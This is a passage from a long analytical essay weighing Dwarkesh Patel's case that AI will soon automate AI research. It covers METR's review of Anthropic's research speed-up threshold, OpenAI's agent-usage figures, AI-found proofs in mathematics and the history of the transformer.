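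People disagree about this partly because they have different views of how AI research works, so more data may not bring them to agree. *When AI Builds AI*, a January report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned of this problem before METR's assessment. People who think labour limits research will see a twofold acceleration as the start of a much larger one, while those who think compute is the limit can accept the same figure and expect it to level off. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing how much its research compute has grown.

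### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

METR was already checking Anthropic's statements about automated research before the assessment. In February, Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in a review published in May, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of employees and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of other evidence that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't automate research.

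Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still considered the risk from automated research low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, said that Anthropic held this view with "noticeably less conviction", partly because the company's best tests had become too easy for the models.

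METR also read the private version, which was less definite about the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by describing this as about two rather than below two.

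The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra summarises the version in force since July, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

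METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic changed its position within days. In the filing for its planned share sale, it first said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought, based on METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

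The policy allows this, since expected progress counts as much as observed progress. But Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it shouldn't count as a second measurement confirming METR's. The forecast still deserves some weight, because Anthropic knows more than any outsider about the models it is training. Tadepalli's objection bears on the second condition, because the policy requires Anthropic to exclude explanations such as compute. But even if he is right, the condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

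### What the companies' usage figures measure

Patel also cites the use of coding agents at OpenAI, measured in dollars. Among its researchers, the heaviest 10% of users went from using around $1,000 a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Emberson explains in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that these figures value the usage at API prices, the rates outside customers pay to run the models from their own software, rather than at what OpenAI paid. A sevenfold rise in about three months is a little under three doublings, consistent with doubling roughly every month. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the top figure had reached $23,000 a day by November.

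Usage of this kind is an input to research, like salaries or chips. Suppose a researcher used to think about ten ideas and test the best one, and now has agents test all ten overnight. The same tenfold increase in usage may speed up progress a lot if the researcher was bad at guessing which idea was best, but hardly at all if their first choice was usually right.

The growth in usage is still some evidence that the agents are useful. OpenAI could sell the computing power to customers or use it for other experiments, so it presumably considers the agents worth their cost. But few people dispute that they are useful, and the growth is little help in judging whether progress is 10% faster or twice as fast.

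OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. It warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

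The same post reports that OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its human researchers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as three days' work, but the figure measures only how long the agents run. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, therefore rejects the idea that AI has made OpenAI's research three times as fast.

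OpenAI's follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), separates these measures more clearly. It counts agent usage as an input, and code changes, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as outputs. Of the outputs, only the index measures whether the models are getting better, because a company can change more code and run more experiments without learning anything useful.

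The follow-up also includes some results on where the agents still fall short. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and did well on 79% of checks on training runs, Udinmwen reports. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models for users. If agents fail at a necessary part of a project, the researcher still has to do that part, however quickly the agents finish the rest.

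Anthropic's figure seems closer to a measure of automation. Patel reports that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. He puts the verb in quotation marks, and it could mean choosing a project's question and interpreting the answer, or carrying out a plan that a person wrote. It also matters whether the 26% is a share of tasks, hours or something else, because a company could give Claude many small tasks while people keep the few that determine what it learns.

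If Claude leads 26% of the work, the implied speed-up is fairly small, even assuming that people spend no time on that share. Working at their old speed on the other 74%, they would finish everything in 74% of the time, making them 1.35 times as fast. That is far less than the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect should be larger. By the same calculation, researchers would be twice as fast if Claude led half of the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest for AI.

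## Mathematics: what AI solved and what Patel infers from it

The second step in Patel's argument is AI's record in mathematics. This record is easier to verify than the evidence on how AI speeds up research, because anyone with enough computing power can check a formal proof, while outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of the evidence on research.

### From four-digit sums to open problems

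Patel says that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 they could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025, he says, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious contest for school pupils.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team behind OpenAI's gold explained part of that jump. Earlier models had thought about a problem for seconds, while the gold-winning model could think for hours. The team still saw a large gap between the Olympiad and real research. Somebody has already solved every Olympiad problem, and a talented teenager can solve one in an afternoon.

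In early 2026 AI began to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Patel recalls sceptics saying at the time that perhaps nobody had seriously tried these problems and a similar solution was already in the literature. Another worry was selection bias, since a list of solved problems means little without the number that AI tried and failed to solve. Patel discussed this with the mathematician Terence Tao in a March podcast episode. Early in the year, Epoch AI also interviewed the mathematician Daniel Litt, partly about whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem.

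Harder results followed quickly. As the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), AI disproved the well-known unit distance conjecture in May. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published ten more proofs in mathematics and computer science.

By October, the available data gave a rough answer to the worry about selection bias. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. If each family settles one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. OpenAI had verified only about half of the manuscripts when it released them, so the true rate could be lower, though even 5% would be 200 problems.

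### The Navier–Stokes problem

Patel's last stage is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company announced on 8 September. Scientific American noted that it was only the second Millennium Prize problem anyone had solved. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is any outside force. The equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces that cause it on the right. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

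The question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a place where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing the motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space for A and in periodically repeating space for B. Under statements C and D, the flow can break down in those two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

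OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* states the exact theorem: for every positive viscosity, a fluid can start at rest and reach unbounded speed in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

For any flow that blows up, moving every term except *f* to the other side of the equation gives the force needed to produce that flow. Producing a blowup is therefore easy if the force can be infinite too. The agents had the harder task of finding a flow whose terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. Their flow is a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up.

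*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls the forced version much easier and less interesting. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force as well, but he hasn't released its numerical part.

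#### What people contributed

The basic approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they stack an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions on top of each other, and the combination has a singularity. The force behind each layer is smooth, but the combined force is not, so their results did not qualify for the prize. AI helped two competing groups complete the remaining step, which was to make the combined force smooth.

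One was OpenAI, and the other was Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked for about a year with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof of blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity.

People at OpenAI also made several important decisions during the 88-hour run:

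- They started it on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems.
- They gave separate groups of agents different versions of each problem, so that some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others that they break down.
- When nearly 100 agents settled the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours, they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
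- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

Navier–Stokes accounted for a little under half of the roughly 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much the company owed to the rival pair. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on forcing, an often-ignored part of the problem, only after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was public. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

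The rumour alone matters a little to Patel's argument. Someone who has heard that a famous problem has just been solved will spend much more on it than someone who thinks it might take another century. An AI researcher working on an unsolved question would usually have no such hint. On the other hand, mathematicians everywhere could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and the two groups that completed the pair's programme were both using AI.

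### Two more proofs within ten days of the essay

A week after Patel's essay came out, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on one line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value.

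Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all four of his own computer checks also passed, including one with a second, independently written checker.

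*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude for months on this proof, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That sounds more like a proof that connects existing fields, and Sanderson told Patel in June that such a proof would be little evidence of wider ability.

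On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs that VP ≠ VNP. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that they appeared five hours apart. The 47-year-old conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant has some minus signs. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant, but the proofs establish that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

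### How checkable answers help a model learn

Patel stresses that mathematics is a wholly verifiable domain, meaning that a computer can check whether an answer is right. This helps because of how companies train models with reinforcement learning. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes the basic ingredients, a task with criteria for success and many attempts at it. For mathematics the process goes roughly like this:

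1. The company collects problems with known answers, or states them in a formal language such as Lean.
2. The model attempts each problem many times, and the attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. A program scores every attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by checking the formal proof.
4. Training changes the model slightly, so that the reasoning in successful attempts becomes more likely and the reasoning in failed ones less likely.
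5. The improved model moves on to harder problems, and the process repeats.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. One common training method scores each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the group's average score. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the average is 0.01, so the success counts for +0.99 and each failure for −0.01. Training then strongly reinforces the successful attempt. This requires a checker to identify which attempt succeeded.

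If all 100 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. So the company also needs a supply of problems that are hard for the current model but not impossible, and somebody or something has to produce them.

Checking also helps after training, because a company can let a model try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that pass. The Navier–Stokes run didn't work quite like this. The agents found the proof first, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. During the 88 hours they worked on the proof, the agents must have relied largely on their own judgement of unfinished arguments. This supports Patel's analogy, since an AI researcher would also have to judge promising but unfinished ideas.

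A formal check covers only the statement written in the formal language. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written paper with its Lean code and argues that at least one step, Lemma 8.6, became weaker in translation. The Lean theorem can still be correct, but the code does not guarantee every step in the paper. People have to check that the formal question is the one they meant to ask, which is much harder when the question is whether something makes AI smarter.

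### Ord's objection

Ord published his essay on 23 August, two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result. He accepts that AI is automating proof but thinks proof is only one part of mathematics, and not the most interesting part. Mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on calculation, and mathematics continued after computers took that over. He places the skills of asking the right questions and founding new fields above proof.

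Patel argues that there are too many possible mathematical questions to find the good ones by exhaustive search. The possible statements that fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them one by one, and could prove any true statement in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the last stars burned out. Being able to judge whether a question is interesting doesn't solve this, because there isn't time to look at each one. Human mathematicians somehow go almost directly to the good questions.

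Ord also quantifies how much the question contributes. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the yes-or-no question it answers already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds the last one. This count shows how much whoever poses the question has already narrowed the possibilities, though it doesn't measure how hard the answer is to find.

New fields matter even more to him. Before probability theory, people lacked the words to ask about expectation and variance. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet no one thought of them for two thousand years.

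The kind of training described above has no obvious way to teach either skill. There is no good benchmark for asking questions, so there is no reliable reward for it. Ord says there is very little evidence either way, and that AI may acquire these abilities "very swiftly".

Litt (2026) had described a related worry on 11 August in *The End of Mathematics*, a story in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls anyway. He presents it as a future to avoid, not a prediction. The Riemann proof gives the worry some support. Torres reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's human-readable guide is 265 pages long and still takes its main inequality from thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

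### Patel's two replies

Patel quotes Ord with approval but uses the point to argue the opposite. He argues that because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions", such abilities are less necessary than people thought. This is correct, within limits, and is evidence against the expectation that famous problems would need a mind like Galois's.

But people gave AI a powerful question to work on. The Clay Institute posed it in 2000, in four precise versions, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied a good idea of where to look. The reply shows only that AI can go extremely far once people have chosen the question and suggested where to look. An AI company could still benefit enormously from such a system, but it would need people to choose the questions. Patel predicts AI that matches the best human researchers, who choose their own.

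Patel's second reply is that AI companies want working methods more than theory, so the gap Ord describes matters less to them. Working through random conjectures adds little to mathematics, but he thinks the equivalent in machine learning would be "enormously valuable". His main example of a fairly easy discovery that came late is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks researchers could have invented it two years sooner.

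This answers the part about new fields better than the part about questions. Ord compares asking questions in mathematics to forming hypotheses in science, and AI research has the same difficulty. There are far too many possible changes to a training recipe for a company to test them all or try them at random, so an automated researcher needs some of the taste that Ord says nobody has yet measured. It may need less taste than a mathematician does, because a company can state its overall goal in advance.

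### How a research question in AI differs from a mathematical problem

Patel's second reply depends on AI research being similar enough to the mathematics AI is good at. With one exception, the differences between them make AI research harder to automate.

| | Mathematical problem | Research question in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | The model's own thinking | The thinking, plus compute to train and test models |
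| Noise in the result | None, as a checker gives the same verdict every time | Identical training runs give slightly different scores |
| Clarity of success | A correct proof settles the question | A better score may or may not mean a smarter model |
| Value of partial success | Usually small, since most of a proof isn't a proof | Often large, since small gains add up |

The abstract of a Princeton University talk, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, gives a price of $20 to $30 per problem for a system that proves Olympiad-style theorems. Patel says that his study of whether data or architecture explains more of the progress in training cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. For $100,000, the Princeton system could attempt between 3,300 and 5,000 problems. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Patel's study covered seven years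 of datasets and designs, and many experiments are much smaller. A hard enough mathematics problem can also cost millions of dollars, as Navier–Stokes shows. But failed attempts in AI research use up training runs as well as thinking, whereas those in mathematics use only thinking.

Noise in test scores can make useless ideas look like discoveries. Suppose an automated researcher tests 1,000 ideas, of which only ten work, and accepts any idea whose score beats the old recipe by two standard errors. About 2.3% of the useless ideas, or 23, will pass by luck. If the ten good ideas improve the score just enough to have an even chance of passing, five of them will. The researcher then has 28 apparent discoveries, including 23 false ones that a proof checker would have rejected.

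Rerunning those 28 takes little compute compared with the first thousand tests, and it would remove nearly all the false ones and about half of the real ones. So noise makes AI research slower and more expensive, but not impossible to automate. Repeating a test is much less practical when it requires a very large model, because a company may be able to afford only one run.

Patel's case depends on good proxies for success, because repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. One such proxy is held-out loss, a model's average prediction error on text it hasn't seen.

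**Partial success** is the exception, and it favours Patel. If a company finds 14 independent ways to make training 5% more efficient, together they almost double its efficiency (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98). None of them has to be deep, and it doesn't much matter which 14 the company finds. A 9% success rate on a list of open problems would disappoint a mathematician who cared about one particular problem, but the same rate would be very good in AI research if the failed attempts used few resources.

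So Patel's second reply holds up well on theory, since AI research may well need fewer new concepts than mathematics does. It holds up less well on the resources required, because AI research gives a model fewer chances to learn from attempts that take few resources and have clear results. Patel's forecast requires the first difference to matter more than the second.

### Hilton's forecast of superhuman mathematics without broad automation

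Success in mathematics may also be weak evidence of AI's progress elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, argued this soon after the 2025 Olympiad golds in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He found it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

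He defined a vastly superhuman AI as one that could take a problem and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, as long as a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. He thought this was a serious possibility within four to eight years. It would need scale, a way to generate suitable problems automatically, and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. He considered the last two within reach.

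Other work doesn't have such an easy source of feedback. A company teaching a model to run a small business might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and Hilton thought the infrastructure for collecting this kind of data could take several years to build. He expected such tasks to lag mathematics by two to five years or more. As a rough check, he extrapolated AI companies' revenues, which were then about 0.01% of world output. Even if they grew tenfold every four years, they would reach only about 1% by 2033.

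So far events fit the order he described. Mathematics has advanced very fast, but Patel still can't get a model to edit his videos. Hilton's explanation also relies only on mathematical results being easy to check, so the breakthroughs of 2026 aren't by themselves a sign that AI is about to become good at everything.

But Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which is the subject of Patel's forecast. Hilton said he considered it a very salient possibility on the same timescale. His scenario therefore describes what would happen if this feedback loop didn't start or had little effect.

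A commenter replied that this omission might matter a lot. An AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check could do many coding tasks and some small-scale research, and fully automating research engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast. That is half of the sixfold acceleration Patel expects, and the commenter thought even a threefold speedup would require strong performance on some tasks that no formal checker can score.

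## The transformer: could combining known ideas have produced it sooner?

Patel uses the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in June 2017, as his main example of what persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields could do for AI research. He credits the argument to his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher with a "perennially half-finished" blog post on how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already saw that attention, the transformer's central operation, could make training more parallel and carry information across longer texts.

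*You Could've Invented Transformers*, a proposal on the writer Gwern's website, presents a similar idea. It calls for a tutorial that would start from the simplest language models and build up to the transformer step by step. The tutorial's writer would already know the transformer's design, but Douglas's claim is about people who didn't, so it depends on what they had to work with.

### What attention computes

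A language model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention updates a word's vector by mixing in information from other words, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The network calculates three new vectors for every word: a query, a key and a value. The better one word's query matches another word's key, the more the other word's value contributes to the update.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write the calculation for all words at once:

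Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and *d* is the length of each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax turns a row of scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

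Take the sentence "Anna saw herself". To update "herself", the network compares its query with all three keys. With invented dot products and keys four numbers long, so that √d is 2, the calculation is:

| Word | Dot product | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| herself | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The new vector for "herself" is 0.67 times the value of "Anna", plus 0.09 times the value of "saw", plus 0.24 times the value of "herself". It contains a lot of information about Anna, which helps a translation system work out whom "herself" refers to.

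Dividing by √d matters when keys are long. The 2017 paper used keys of 64 numbers. If those numbers are random with a variance of 1, the dot products have a standard deviation of 8, and a word whose dot product is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight. Without the division, one word would get nearly all the weight, and training would barely adjust the rest.

### Why the transformer trains in parallel

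Earlier translation systems mostly used recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and update a running summary after each word. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this is slow because each summary depends on the one before it, so a computer has to calculate them one by one. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, also has to run in sequence. A 1,000-word text takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors a company has.

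Attention has no such chain. The whole text is available during training, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compare all the words in one large matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. A mask gives later words zero weight, so the word being predicted can't influence the prediction. The trained model still generates its output one word at a time.

Attention also links distant words directly. In a recurrent network, information from the first word has to survive 49 updates to reach the fiftieth.

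The drawback, which Patel pointed out in 2025, is that computation rises steeply with the length of the text, because the network compares every word with every other. This hardly mattered for translation. By the formulas in the 2017 paper, when each word's vector has 512 numbers, an attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence and about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text.

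### The parts that existed by 2016

Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier work for most of their components:

- Attention in translation came from Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio in 2014. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes their system, which combined attention with a recurrent network, as a breakthrough in machine translation.
- Residual connections came from He and colleagues, who work on image recognition, in a 2016 conference paper. They add each layer's input to its output, so that signals can pass through many layers without fading.
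- Attention within a single sentence appeared in work by Cheng, Dong and Lapata in 2016. Parikh and colleagues published an attention model with no recurrent network the same year.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep training stable, came from Ba, Kiros and Hinton in 2016.

These dates don't support the "two years", because only the first of the four parts was available in June 2015. Even allowing for drafts that circulated before publication, combining published parts could have produced the transformer perhaps only a year sooner. Someone working in 2015 would also have had to invent attention within a sentence and find another way to train a deep stack of layers. This may have been possible, but it is a stronger claim than saying that researchers overlooked a combination of known ideas.

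Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the people best placed to see the combination, also took some time to reach it. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on the attention model without recurrence and later proposed replacing recurrent networks, the idea that became the transformer. He and seven colleagues published the transformer paper in 2017.

### What the 2017 paper added

The new step was to translate using attention alone, without recurrence or convolution (a method that processes small neighbourhoods of words). Without recurrence, the network would have had no information about word order and could not have distinguished "Anna saw Tom" from "Tom saw Anna". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. They also used eight parallel attention operations, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Some heads seemed to learn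 grammar, and others learned to connect a pronoun to the word it stood for.

They measured the result in BLEU, a score of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The table compares two sizes of transformer with ConvS2S, a convolutional system that Facebook researchers published a month earlier. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models.

| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Operations to train, English–German |
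|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In translation into German, the base model beat the best earlier ensemble with about 4% of the ensemble's training computation. The base model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs, and the big model in three and a half days. The French result is less certain, because one passage in the paper gives the big model's score as 41.0, which would put it behind the ensemble.

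### What the example says about AI research

Several things in this history support Patel. The parts were public by 2016, and a half-day experiment was enough to show the gain in German translation. The design also worked well with some parts changed. On a separate set of German test sentences, using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, and learned position markers did almost as well as the sine and cosine pattern. So a crude first version might have looked promising, although these experiments changed one thing at a time in a design that already worked.

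Developing the transformer also took persistence. The paper's contribution note credits Niki Parmar with building, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", and two other authors with spending "countless long days" on the software. An AI that never tires of such work could have been very useful to the team.

Hardware seems a weaker objection than one might expect. The transformer suits GPUs because it consists largely of big matrix multiplications, but GPUs were common before 2017. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their P100s could sustain 9.5 trillion operations a second, compared with 3.7 trillion for the older K40. At those speeds, the base model would have taken about 31 hours to train on eight K40s and the big one nine days, assuming they fitted in memory. The slower chips would have been more of a problem for testing the many model variants, since each experiment would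 have taken 2.6 times as long.

The bigger problem is hindsight, which hides the combinations that would have failed. Suppose a researcher in 2016 had a list of 30 promising ideas and knew that five of them belonged together, but not which five. There are 142,506 ways to choose five. If each test took 12 hours on an eight-GPU machine, a thousand such machines would need 71 days to test every combination once. A large AI company could afford that today, but each set of ideas can fit together in many ways, and each version needs tuning. The researcher would also have to put the right ideas on the list.

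It is also unclear whether a two-year delay would be evidence that AI could find such ideas sooner. If the transformer was easy to find in 2015, many capable people with the same papers and a strong incentive missed it. Perhaps there were still too few of them, or they were too specialised, and an AI with wide knowledge would have done better. But good combinations may be hard to recognise in advance, in which case an AI could miss them too.

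#### What a translation score could not show

The transformer mattered far more than its two-point gain in BLEU suggested. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, argues that its advantage over LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the time, grows as models get bigger. A small experiment would therefore have understated that advantage. A small experiment on translation into French might even have led to the transformer's rejection, because the base model scored more than two points below ConvS2S. The base model had used only about a fiftieth of the computation, so a careful researcher would still have been interested, but an automated search that kept only the highest scores would have discarded it.

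The same post has another example. Until 2022, companies divided their compute poorly between making models larger and training them on more text. The author suspects that the correction took years partly because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became huge.

Patel has a reasonable answer to part of this. Researchers built the transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it then proved good at predicting text and generating images. He thinks this happens because learning methods are general, so an improvement on one task tends to carry over to others. If he is right, an AI researcher needn't foresee a discovery's later uses. The 2017 team did have some evidence of generality, since their design also parsed the grammar of English sentences well.

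But a company still has to choose which discoveries to try at full scale. If its AI researchers produce a hundred small improvements a week, and the benefit of one will grow with scale, the company needs a way to find it without paying for a hundred very large training runs. Experiments at several sizes would help, because the company could look for an improvement whose advantage grows with size.

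### Giving AI only the literature of the time

A fair test of Douglas's claim would use a model trained only on text from before June 2015, along with the computing power researchers had then. The experimenters would ask it to improve machine translation without hinting that attention might be enough. They would also need to count everything it proposed, since finding the transformer among ten suggestions would be much more impressive than among ten thousand.

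Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model of this kind, which they trained on English text from before 1931. They want to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 patent or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. Their model is still far too weak to do this. After seeing a few examples of modern computer code, it can write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Its best result was a decoder for a simple cipher, which it made by changing a plus to a minus in the encoding program.

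Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws of 1933 because some later text had got past the filter. Such a leak would be a serious problem in a test involving the transformer, since a single page from 2018 could reveal the answer.

The most famous proposal of this type came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin reports on one attempt in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). An independent researcher, Michael Hla, trained a model on text from before 1900, then described to it experimental results and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light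 breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

Patel proposes an even harder version, using only text up to 1700, as a measure of general intelligence. That would leave out two centuries of the mathematics and physics that Einstein relied on. Relativity may be the wrong comparison for AI research. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with them, partly because there was so little data to suggest them. The inventors of the transformer, by contrast, had plenty of data and could test an idea overnight.

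#### Making a model forget

Training a strong model from scratch on old text is expensive, so other researchers take an existing model and try to remove one discovery from it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed this as a test of whether AI can create knowledge, provided the researchers also remove whatever would give the discovery away.

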